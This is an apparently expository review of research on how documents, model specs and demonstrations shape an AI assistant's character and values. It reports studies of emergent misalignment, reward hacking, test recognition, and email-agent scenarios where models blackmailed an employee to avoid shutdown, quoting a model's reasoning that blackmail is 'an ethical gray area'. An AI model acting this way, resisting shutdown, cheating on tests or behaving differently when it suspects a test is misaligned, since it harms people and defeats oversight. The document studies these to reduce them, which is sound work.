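Some facts about a single case are also safe to teach. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, says that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. Koyluoglu mentions an older driving project, *Learning by Cheating*, in which an agent that saw the exact state of the scene taught one that saw only camera images. The images showed much of what the teacher knew, such as where the other cars were.

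Koyluoglu's experiments include both kinds of fact. In each, a small model learned to write advice for another model from a teacher that had seen the correct answers. In a simulated web shop, the advice named the exact options to click, such as a size or colour. The customer's request stated these, so the small model could copy them. Its advice raised the share of successful purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. In a test of database queries, the most useful facts were the names of tables and columns, which the small model couldn't see. There, its advice brought only about a quarter of the improvement that the teacher's advice did.

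Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, got good results by giving a teacher model information about single tasks. For each customer-service or travel-planning task, this information showed what a stronger model had done, such as which customer's record it had looked up. The teacher and the student shared one network and trained together. The training rewarded success and penalised the teacher for straying too far from the student's behaviour. On new tasks, without any hints, the student did better than models trained first to imitate the stronger model's full reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

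This result probably depends on the tools. A student that has learned to look customers up can find a new customer's details, which the library model can't do without a catalogue. The student also learned from rewards, not only by matching the teacher. The result therefore limits the claim that facts about single tasks never transfer, but it is compatible with the formula.

### Facts in documents and facts in the Assistant's replies

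Developers sometimes need a model to learn new facts, including facts about its own role. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to teach Claude its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They generated documents about the constitution that resembled ordinary pre-training text. They also turned each document into a chat where a user asks a question and the Assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. They trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

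The models trained on documents remembered the facts better and invented fewer answers. This held for every style of document tested, from statements of what Anthropic wants Claude to be like to descriptions of how Claude tends to behave. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, these models did only slightly better.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns most of its facts from documents and learns how to use them mainly from chats. When the Assistant states something in a chat that is unfamiliar to the model, training could teach the model either that the statement is true or that the Assistant makes things up when asked about that subject. Either lesson would make the recorded reply easier to predict, but the second would lead the model to invent more answers.

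The two formats contained nearly the same information, so missing content is an unlikely explanation. But documents may be a better format for teaching the model facts, because they resemble the text from which it learned its other facts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the chats taught a habit of invention. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

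Researchers could test the idea by training one copy of a model on chats in which the Assistant states only facts the model already knows, and another copy on similar chats with unfamiliar facts. They would then ask both copies about subjects that neither set of chats covered. If training on unfamiliar facts teaches a general habit of invention, the second copy should invent more answers. If the habit is limited to the subjects in training, the copies should differ only on further questions about those subjects.

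A model can also learn facts about a role without adopting it. After training on the documents, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference remained when the later chat training included replies that followed the constitution, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too.

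## Same lines, different characters: what demonstrations leave open

Documents about a role can also change what a model learns from later demonstrations of it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same demonstrations, and the models ended up with different values.

In the demonstrations, the Assistant said which cheeses it liked, preferring cream cheese to Brie, for example. A character might have that taste because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is popular in America, or for no particular reason. These characters would all say the same lines about cheese, but they might disagree about cars or paintings.

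### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution. Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on invented documents that discuss the spec. The cheese experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote two specs. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability, the other by a liking for American things.
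2. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.
4. They asked both copies about subjects that the conversations never mentioned, and measured how often the answers matched each value.

The first copy consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Across four training runs, the documents had a stronger effect when followed by the cheese conversations than when followed only by general instruction training.

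The same method reduced serious misconduct in tests where a model works as a company's email agent and learns that it may be replaced. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases before training, in 48% after demonstrations of good conduct with written reasoning, and in 5% after both documents and demonstrations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54%, 14% and 7%. With far more demonstrations, Qwen3's rate of harmful actions fell close to zero even without the documents, so the documents helped most when demonstrations were scarce.

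A bare rule also fits several characters, including one who looks for loopholes. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. After training on the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explaining the reasons cut it to 2%.

### The cheese experiment on six models

Documents that praise American things could make a model pro-American without any help from the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects. Let T be how often a model expresses the value. Their measure is

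(T with documents and cheese − T with cheese only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 40% to 50% on their own, and from 45% to 70% when the cheese conversations follow. The measure is then 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. It would be zero if the documents had the same effect with or without the cheese conversations.

| Model | Affordability | America |
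|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, Gemma's result for America is marginal, and the other five can't be told apart from zero. So there is a combined effect, but it is small and varies from model to model. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't have all the original data and scoring code, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

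### Who would say this line?

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect such effects. Marks and colleagues propose that each training example raises the question of what sort of character would give this reply to this message, and that training makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

P(character | lines) ∝ P(character) · P(line 1 | character) · P(line 2 | character) · …

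If thrifty and patriotic characters are equally likely to say every line about cheese, the lines don't change the odds between them. The starting odds then determine which character the model adopts, and the documents can shift those odds.

Statements about a character can change how a model plays it, even without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

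### Insecure code, requested and unrequested

The best-known evidence for this kind of inference is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In other conversations, the model expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. In another case, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

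The rule above shows how such a change could happen. Suppose three possible characters write insecure code without being asked in 1%, 40% and 90% of their replies.

| Character | Before training | After 1 insecure reply | After 5 insecure replies | After 5, if the user asked for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 98.0% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 41.5% | 24.8% | 1.9% |
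| Malicious | 0.1% | 4.9% | 75.2% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that all three characters are equally likely to comply with a request for insecure code, so you can't tell from the replies which one is writing. The numbers are invented, but the real experiment had the same outcome. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this method, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

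Inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity that became stronger after training of this kind. The misbehaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training drew on characters the model had already learned. However, patterns that existed before fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones it creates.

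On this account, developers should choose demonstrations partly by what they imply about the speaker. For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to reply either "I don't know" or "I can't say" when users ask about them. Either reply would hide the instructions, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

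### When 164 examples outweigh the documents

If training works like Bayes' rule, documents should matter much less once the demonstrations favour one character. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which shares out the work by fixed rules that don't refer to cost, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

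One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, was trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who seek profit. Both copies were then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two motives led to the same choice. On new voyages where the motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

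The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the clerk acted on the opposite motive to the one in the documents. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

This reversal is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it look. The remaining examples fitted both motives, so every example that could distinguish them favoured the new one. Suppose a profit-seeking clerk picks the cheapest crew in 90% of conflicts and a charter-following clerk does so in 10%. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds of the profit-seeker by 9, so three would cancel starting odds of 729 to 1 against. After 164, the documents' influence would be negligible. The first copy ended up close to a pure profit-seeker, but the second stopped about halfway, so training updates a model less completely than exact inference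 would.

Another of their experiments fits the theory less well. They trained models on documents about eight rules of "Python 4", a fictional programming language, and then on programs that used only four of them. A programmer who follows those four rules probably knows the others, so if the models were inferring a character, they should have used all eight more often. But the largest model's use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%, and the smallest model's fell from 48% to 9%.

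Models learned undemonstrated rules somewhat better in the shipping world. The charter had seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five, even when every example followed the charter. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. Models followed the five demonstrated clauses even without the documents.

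The training method also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model on ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points. When they used reinforcement learning on the same task, without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points and the model came to prefer the cheapest crew. The demonstrations and the rewards fitted both motives equally well, so the difference must come from how each method changes the model.

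After the 164 examples, the first copy still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the reversal.

Later training can also weaken the documents' effect, even when it doesn't contradict them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Baines and colleagues found that the effect was more resistant to later training for the email agent. When 2% of the demonstrations showed bad conduct, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 31% of cases with the documents and 65% without them. With no bad demonstrations, the rate with the documents was 6%.

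### A part with half a page of description

In the 2025 essay *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that developers of early AI assistants asked models to predict a character who barely existed. Pre-training text contained almost no transcripts of a helpful AI assistant, and developers specified little more than that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to giving an actor half a page about a role and asking them to improvise.

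A model has to use other text to fill the gaps that demonstrations leave. Later models can draw on what people wrote about earlier assistants and on decades of stories and warnings about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues may have seen a result of this when they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to give the goal as making paperclips, which comes from a famous thought experiment about AI takeover. The researchers consider it extremely unlikely that Claude's training rewarded any such goal.

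Several researchers replied to nostalgebraist. Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write much longer specs, which leave less to fill in. Richard Ngo argued that people also begin with thin descriptions of themselves, such as "I'm polite", and gradually work out what being that way requires. David Krueger asked whether the void was just a new name for underspecification, the problem of training data that fits several goals.

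The main dispute was whether public writing about misaligned AI makes models worse. Evan Hubinger, who agreed with most of the essay, doubted that the effect is large. In his toy example with one good and one bad persona, more such writing might shift the balance by a couple of bits, which would change the odds about fourfold. He expected post-training to have a vastly larger effect. Vivek Hebbar questioned this use of probabilities because real training may be far from Bayesian.

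Sam Marks also doubted that spreading many encouraging stories about AI would help much. If developers mistakenly reward a model for cheating on programming tests, the reward is evidence that the Assistant cheats, regardless of the stories. Developers would have to stop rewarding the cheating or, as in inoculation prompting, make it consistent with good character.

Janus, whose account of models as simulators influenced the essay, was more concerned about how developers remove unwanted traits. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot sometimes behaved erratically under the name Sydney, and later models could learn about it from the web. If developers penalise every mention of Sydney, a model may learn to conceal what it knows. A model without Sydney's traits and a model that hides them would answer the same way in training. Janus would prefer a model that could discuss Sydney openly and explain how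 it differs.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment on the main dispute. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy received neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

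The documents shifted multiple-choice answers about similar situations in the expected direction. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and both copies usually did as well as the third or better. All three performed about the same on average in tests where the model acted as an agent. The copy trained on stories of bad AIs did best on one test of concern for human well-being.

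These results support Hubinger's position for this kind of document. They are weaker evidence against model spec midtraining, because the documents described fictional AIs instead of explaining the Assistant's own values, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed. OpenAI also suggests that documents of either kind may have helped by making misalignment more prominent to the model.

### Is the Assistant all there is?

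Even if developers knew the Assistant's character completely, another part of the system might have goals. Marks and colleagues compare several views.

| View | Where goals could come from |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters; the model simulates them without goals of its own |
| Actor | Another human-like character that is playing the Assistant |
| Narrative | The direction of an implied story, such as a helpful AI that later becomes corrupt |
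| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters |
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The model itself, whose goals may be unlike any human's |

They give an example of how a router could deceive users without a dishonest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, and the lines would be identical. An experimenter might distinguish the two by then asking about an event from 2023, which a lying Alice would know about and Bob would not.

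When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, as a base model might. This counts against the extreme view that the model has strong goals of its own, because such a model would have less reason to stop acting like an assistant when the formatting changed.

The other observation shows that the model does more than predict. The researchers wrote a user message promising one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. Heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed close to even odds.

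Counting only the answers heads and tails, the model gave heads a probability of about 99%. If the coin were fair, the model's expected log loss would be 2.25, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that gave each side one half. The shoggoth view attributes the skew toward heads to the model's own preference. The operating system view is that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other speakers' lines. The narrative view is that the model has learned to expect stories that turn out the way the Assistant wants.

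Marks and colleagues expect characters to explain most of an assistant's behaviour because the model already learns during pre-training how various kinds of people pursue goals. Adapting that knowledge is probably simpler than learning new goals from scratch. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human examples, as it has in chess and Go, so more of it could make characters less important. The researchers had not noticed this shift during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

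The growth of reward-seeking over o3's training doesn't settle the question either. It could reflect a new goal outside any character, or a familiar character, such as a student who works out what the examiner wants.

### Playing a part or modelling itself

The philosopher David Chalmers holds that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic replied on Twitter that the same model can write lines for John F. Kennedy, and that it seems odd to say the model realizes Kennedy. If the Assistant is different, there should be evidence that post-training made it so.

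*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* places the difference in what happens when the model acts on each description. A model that took itself to be Kennedy would find that it couldn't sign a cheque or walk across a room, as the real Kennedy could, and that it knew programming languages he had never heard of. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant will find users, files and a program that runs its code, much as it expected.

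According to the post, developers can invent some traits freely, such as Claude's name. Other traits have to fit evidence developers don't control, including what the model has learned about language models, the results of its actions during reinforcement learning and perhaps its own internal states. The post predicts that if someone told a model it was Kennedy and then trained it on programming tasks, it would be hard to end up with a system that still modelled itself as a 1960s president.

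Nobody appears to have run that experiment. The existing evidence for symmetry between the two characters is mainly that networks seem to represent the Assistant in much the same way as other characters. The post argues that this is unconvincing, because a man called Joe Smith who came to believe he was Jesus would probably use the same parts of his brain as before, and his mistake would show up mainly in poor predictions about himself.

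One reply objects that the post treats the model and the character as a single self. Even while writing Kennedy's lines, an accurate model could represent the fact that it can produce many characters and that its developers tuned it towards one of them. A rational Kennedy character would notice that something was strange. Another reply argues that a human brain normally tracks which of the people it imagines controls its body, and that language models lack much of the wiring behind this.

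On the self-modelling view, false beliefs should be rarest where actions test them. o3's claims about owning a laptop may be an example of a false belief that actions don't test, since a model can describe the laptop without ever having to use it.

### Better assistants, worse predictors

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants that developers had made from them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistants were worse at predicting other people's text, with consistently higher perplexity on nine collections that included encyclopedia articles, news and research papers. If post-training only selected a character, the assistants might have remained good at this.

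The gap appeared even on conversations like those used to train assistants. It remained after the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on each collection, so the ability the assistants had lost was not easy to recover.

The assistants were much better at predicting themselves. When continuing its own text, an assistant gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. The researchers also collected 100 answers from each model to each of 80 prompts. On average, a quarter of an assistant's answers to a prompt shared at least one sentence-length passage word for word. These passages often came in the same order, like the headings of an outline, with more varied text between them.

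*Predicting vs. Acting* argues that some trade-off is unavoidable in a model of fixed size. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to be able to rely on what it will write later, so it helps to avoid continuations that could go in many directions. For the card player, likewise, a first diamond is worth playing only if two more will follow. A model that predicts other people's text, however, has to keep all the uncertainty in their writing.

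The measurements cover a few models from 2023 and 2024 and one training method, so they don't establish that the trade-off is permanent. The paper also suggests combining a separate predictor with an agent. Claude's continuation of the poem request shows that a recent assistant can still write like a base model outside a chat, though a single example is weak evidence about its average loss.

The later studies of simulated users and of Qwen3's false beliefs are consistent with a trade-off, but neither repeated the 2024 comparison of losses on ordinary text.

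A trained assistant still gives a probability to every possible next token, but those probabilities no longer have to match how often any recorded speaker would choose each token. In the coin-flip test, Claude gave heads 88% rather than about 50%, which was a good indication of which task the Assistant preferred. There may be no outside record to predict for the Assistant's own turns, because the model's choice determines what the Assistant says. Such a model is more accurately described as a policy that developers built from a predictor, and how well it still predicts should be tested separately.

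## Blackmail tests: does training on transcripts of good conduct produce it?

Anthropic's attempt to stop its models from blackmailing people is the most direct test of whether training a model on examples of good conduct makes it behave well. In 2025 experiments, a model managed a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an employee called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from many developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Kutasov and colleagues.

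The models often gave reasons for blackmail. In one sample, Claude's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from doing so, called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead.

### Ten thousand transcripts of good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, using three scenes: the blackmail scene, one where the model could sabotage research, and one where it could frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Anthropic had pre-trained it before publishing the blackmail experiments, so the pre-training data could not have included reports of them.

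One straightforward remedy was behaviour cloning. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new scenes with the same structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The model responded to these scenes, and a second model judged the transcripts and discarded every one in which the assistant misbehaved. Fine-tuning the first model on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%.

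A policy that copied those transcripts exactly and treated the test scenes like the training scenes would have scored zero. So either the training had not fully changed the model, or the change did not carry over to the three test scenes. Measuring misconduct on new scenes like those used in training would distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers then added the temporary instructions described earlier while the model wrote its replies, such as to oppose deception, to work openly within established rules, and to argue against an unjust rule but leave the decision to humans. The judge again kept only the transcripts with good conduct. The rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

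Two sample transcripts show how the replies differed. In one, written without the extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats rejects a suggestion to sabotage a rival system. Most of its analysis is about vessel safety, repair times and the upcoming comparison with the rival. In the other, written with the instructions, an assistant has a chance to alter performance data. It notes this would be falsification, says the comparison is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels.

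Both assistants behave well, but the first transcript gives less evidence of why. An assistant that thinks sabotage is wrong might have written it, and so might one that thought sabotage too risky on that occasion. Like the conversations about cheese, the transcript fits several characters, some of which would blackmail Kyle.

### Advice for someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient training dataset, "difficult advice", a user asks the assistant what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The dataset contained no scenes of an AI under threat.

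In one example, the user designs cyber defences for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, because an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers. Recent attacks have moved faster than staff can respond, and the user asks how far to raise the 10% limit. Claude declines to name a number, because that choice belongs to the people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It suggests finding out why the earlier response failed, speeding up approval, and allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

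Anthropic produced the dataset as follows:

1. Claude divided its constitution into sections and invented difficult situations for each.
2. Claude drafted the user's request, then revised it to make it better and more realistic.
3. The model answered, with extra instructions that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
4. A new instance of Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

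| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the three scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Look-alike scenes, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alike scenes, replies written with ethical instructions | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The rate was 2% when the user's request was not revised, within the margin of error, but 19% when the final rewrite of the answer was skipped, barely better than with no training. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on the rewrite, and advice to users was not enough by itself.

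Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a transcript matter more than the actions. Their experiments more firmly support the weaker claim that the quality of the replies matters a great deal. Rewriting an answer to bring it closer to the constitution can change its reasons, its recommendation, its tone and how much it defers to other people. To isolate the reasons, an experimenter could keep the recommendation and length the same and replace only the justification, for instance with one about cost.

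The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment that had played no part in the design of the advice data. Training on look-alike scenes, with either the small or the large set, did not reduce misconduct on that assessment. Anthropic saw something similar in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on look-alike scenes, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

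Training on scenes like the test can therefore leave developers worse informed than before, because the test stops detecting a fault that remains in other situations. The loss on held-out transcripts could also be low despite the fault, since those transcripts would come from the same narrow set of scenes as the training data.

### Why the models blackmailed

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the misconduct. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, other training, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left gaps. They favour the third explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. They suggest that when the model met an unfamiliar scenario with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, treated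 the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and continued it as an AI in such a story might.

In a scene where Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that the safety training had become attached to the Claude character, as the persona selection model would predict. But Sonnet 4 still misbehaved often under the name Claude, so losing the character can't be the whole explanation.

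Another experiment changed the prompts in Anthropic's usual reinforcement learning for harmlessness, in which a user makes a harmful request and the prompt contains few or no other instructions. The researchers kept the requests but added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved somewhat faster on the three test scenes when training included these prompts.

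In the original training, harmful requests nearly always came in a plain chat, so the model could have learned to be careful only in plain chats. Adding useless tools weakens that association. But the researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

They also ran a smaller version of their usual alignment training on a smaller model. The misconduct rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. This suggests that the training was failing to remove an existing habit, and makes it less likely that the training had created it.

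The improved models might instead have learned to recognise tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment on Sonnet 4.5 that supports this in part. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is well below the rates of earlier models, so recognition probably doesn't account for most of the improvement, although the researchers may not have suppressed every sign. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on scenes much like the test, so it had an unusually good chance to learn what such tests look like. The model trained on the advice data had much less chance to learn this, and repeating the experiment on it would show how much of its improvement depends on recognition.

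### Stories about well-behaved AIs

If a model falls back on expectations from pre-training, changing those expectations should change its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves according to Claude's constitution, and then on ordinary chats. The stories were not about blackmail. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats.

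The researchers later wrote about 12,000 stories that also described the AI's thoughts. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

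Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% isn't comparable with Sonnet 4's 22%, because it comes from the blackmail scene alone and from a model that had received only a little chat training after pre-training. The 19% is still far above the 1% reached by training a finished model on the advice data. Blackmail kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to 350 million tokens.

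The models did more than memorise the text. Those that recalled more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less, although none of the later chats taught them how to act in a blackmail scene. The researchers then put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout.

### Six billion parameters and two possible answers

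An earlier experiment supported the idea that stories about AI shape an AI's conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. In one version they removed most text about AI. In two others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes the good choice in one version and the bad choice in the other.

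Each test described a short scenario with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own. For example, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any chat training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
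|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The benefit lasted through chat fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

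After chat training, the model whose earlier training included text about badly behaved AIs made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model did. This result doesn't fit a simple theory that models behave like the AIs described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

The test questions also closely resembled the documents. For each question in the first column, the researchers had written an average of about 2,800 documents about good choices. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that this similarity explained much of the effect. The results in the second column are less open to this objection, since none of the documents came from those questions. But in both sets, the model only had to choose between two written actions, not carry one out. Tice and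 colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for realistic tests with tools.

### The same documents in a larger model

This study was the source of the good and bad documents that OpenAI gave to separate copies of a model in the experiment described earlier. The documents changed models' answers to multiple-choice questions but had little consistent effect on how they behaved in more realistic settings.

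The individual tests are less uniform than that summary. The copy with good examples did best in the agentic tests of collusion between AI agents and of falsifying logs, but worst in one about checking a long document. Blackmail, which OpenAI counted as a chat test, was also an exception. The copy with good examples behaved better there than the copy with bad ones, and both did substantially better than the copy with neither. So OpenAI and Anthropic found an effect in the same direction on the scene they both used.

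The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the rest of the disagreement.

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fictional AIs making one good or bad choice | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs | The documents from Tice and colleagues |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens | Up to about 350 million | About 340 million |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Claude base models | About the size of o4-mini |
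| Later training | Chat and preference training, with some safety examples | Ordinary chats, then harmlessness training in one experiment | Reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training |
| Main tests | Two possible answers | Scenes with tools, and a broader assessment | Two possible answers, chats and scenes with tools |

The later training is the most important difference. Anthropic showed that the benefit survives reinforcement learning that rewards harmless conduct. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code and similar subjects. It also changed conduct, as shown by scores on every chat test except blackmail, which improved during training. Both results could be right if harmlessness training preserves the effect of the documents and training for ability gradually removes it. Nobody has yet combined Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's later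 training, or the reverse.

The content of the documents could also matter, since OpenAI's were about fictional AIs and not about the character the model would play. But OpenAI's documents do show an AI acting well, and such examples seem to help. Later training would not demonstrate two of the rules covered in Baines and colleagues' shipping documents. When the researchers replaced every worked example of those two rules with general descriptions, both models they tested gained less from the documents on those rules. So a lack of examples probably isn't why OpenAI's documents failed to change conduct in its agentic tests.

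OpenAI adds that it tried only one set of documents, without mixing in other text, and that using the documents earlier in training, or using more of them, might work better. It also notes that documents about AI misconduct might make a model better at spotting tests without making it behave better. This could explain why even the bad examples appeared to improve conduct in some of the chats.

### Teaching a belief before rewarding the opposite

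Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested more directly whether documents control what later training teaches. They asked whether documents used before that training could replace inoculation prompting and keep a model that learned to cheat on programming tests from becoming broadly misaligned.

Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates, and approved more of its own cheating. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, so that cheating earned reward.

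The documents made misconduct worse. On a 0-to-1 scale combining ten measures of misconduct, training runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. One measure was a scene in which the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. An inoculation prompt that called cheating acceptable still prevented most of the harm in the model trained without the documents.

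Documents could steer later training when they created a new association. When they linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that overriding an existing association, such as the one between cheating and being a bad character, is harder. Anthropic's documents mostly avoid this difficulty because they describe a good character as good. But the experiment shows that a model's stated beliefs are poor evidence of how it will respond to later rewards. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

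### Other attempts to teach reasons

Two later projects tried parts of Anthropic's recipe on other models, with different results.

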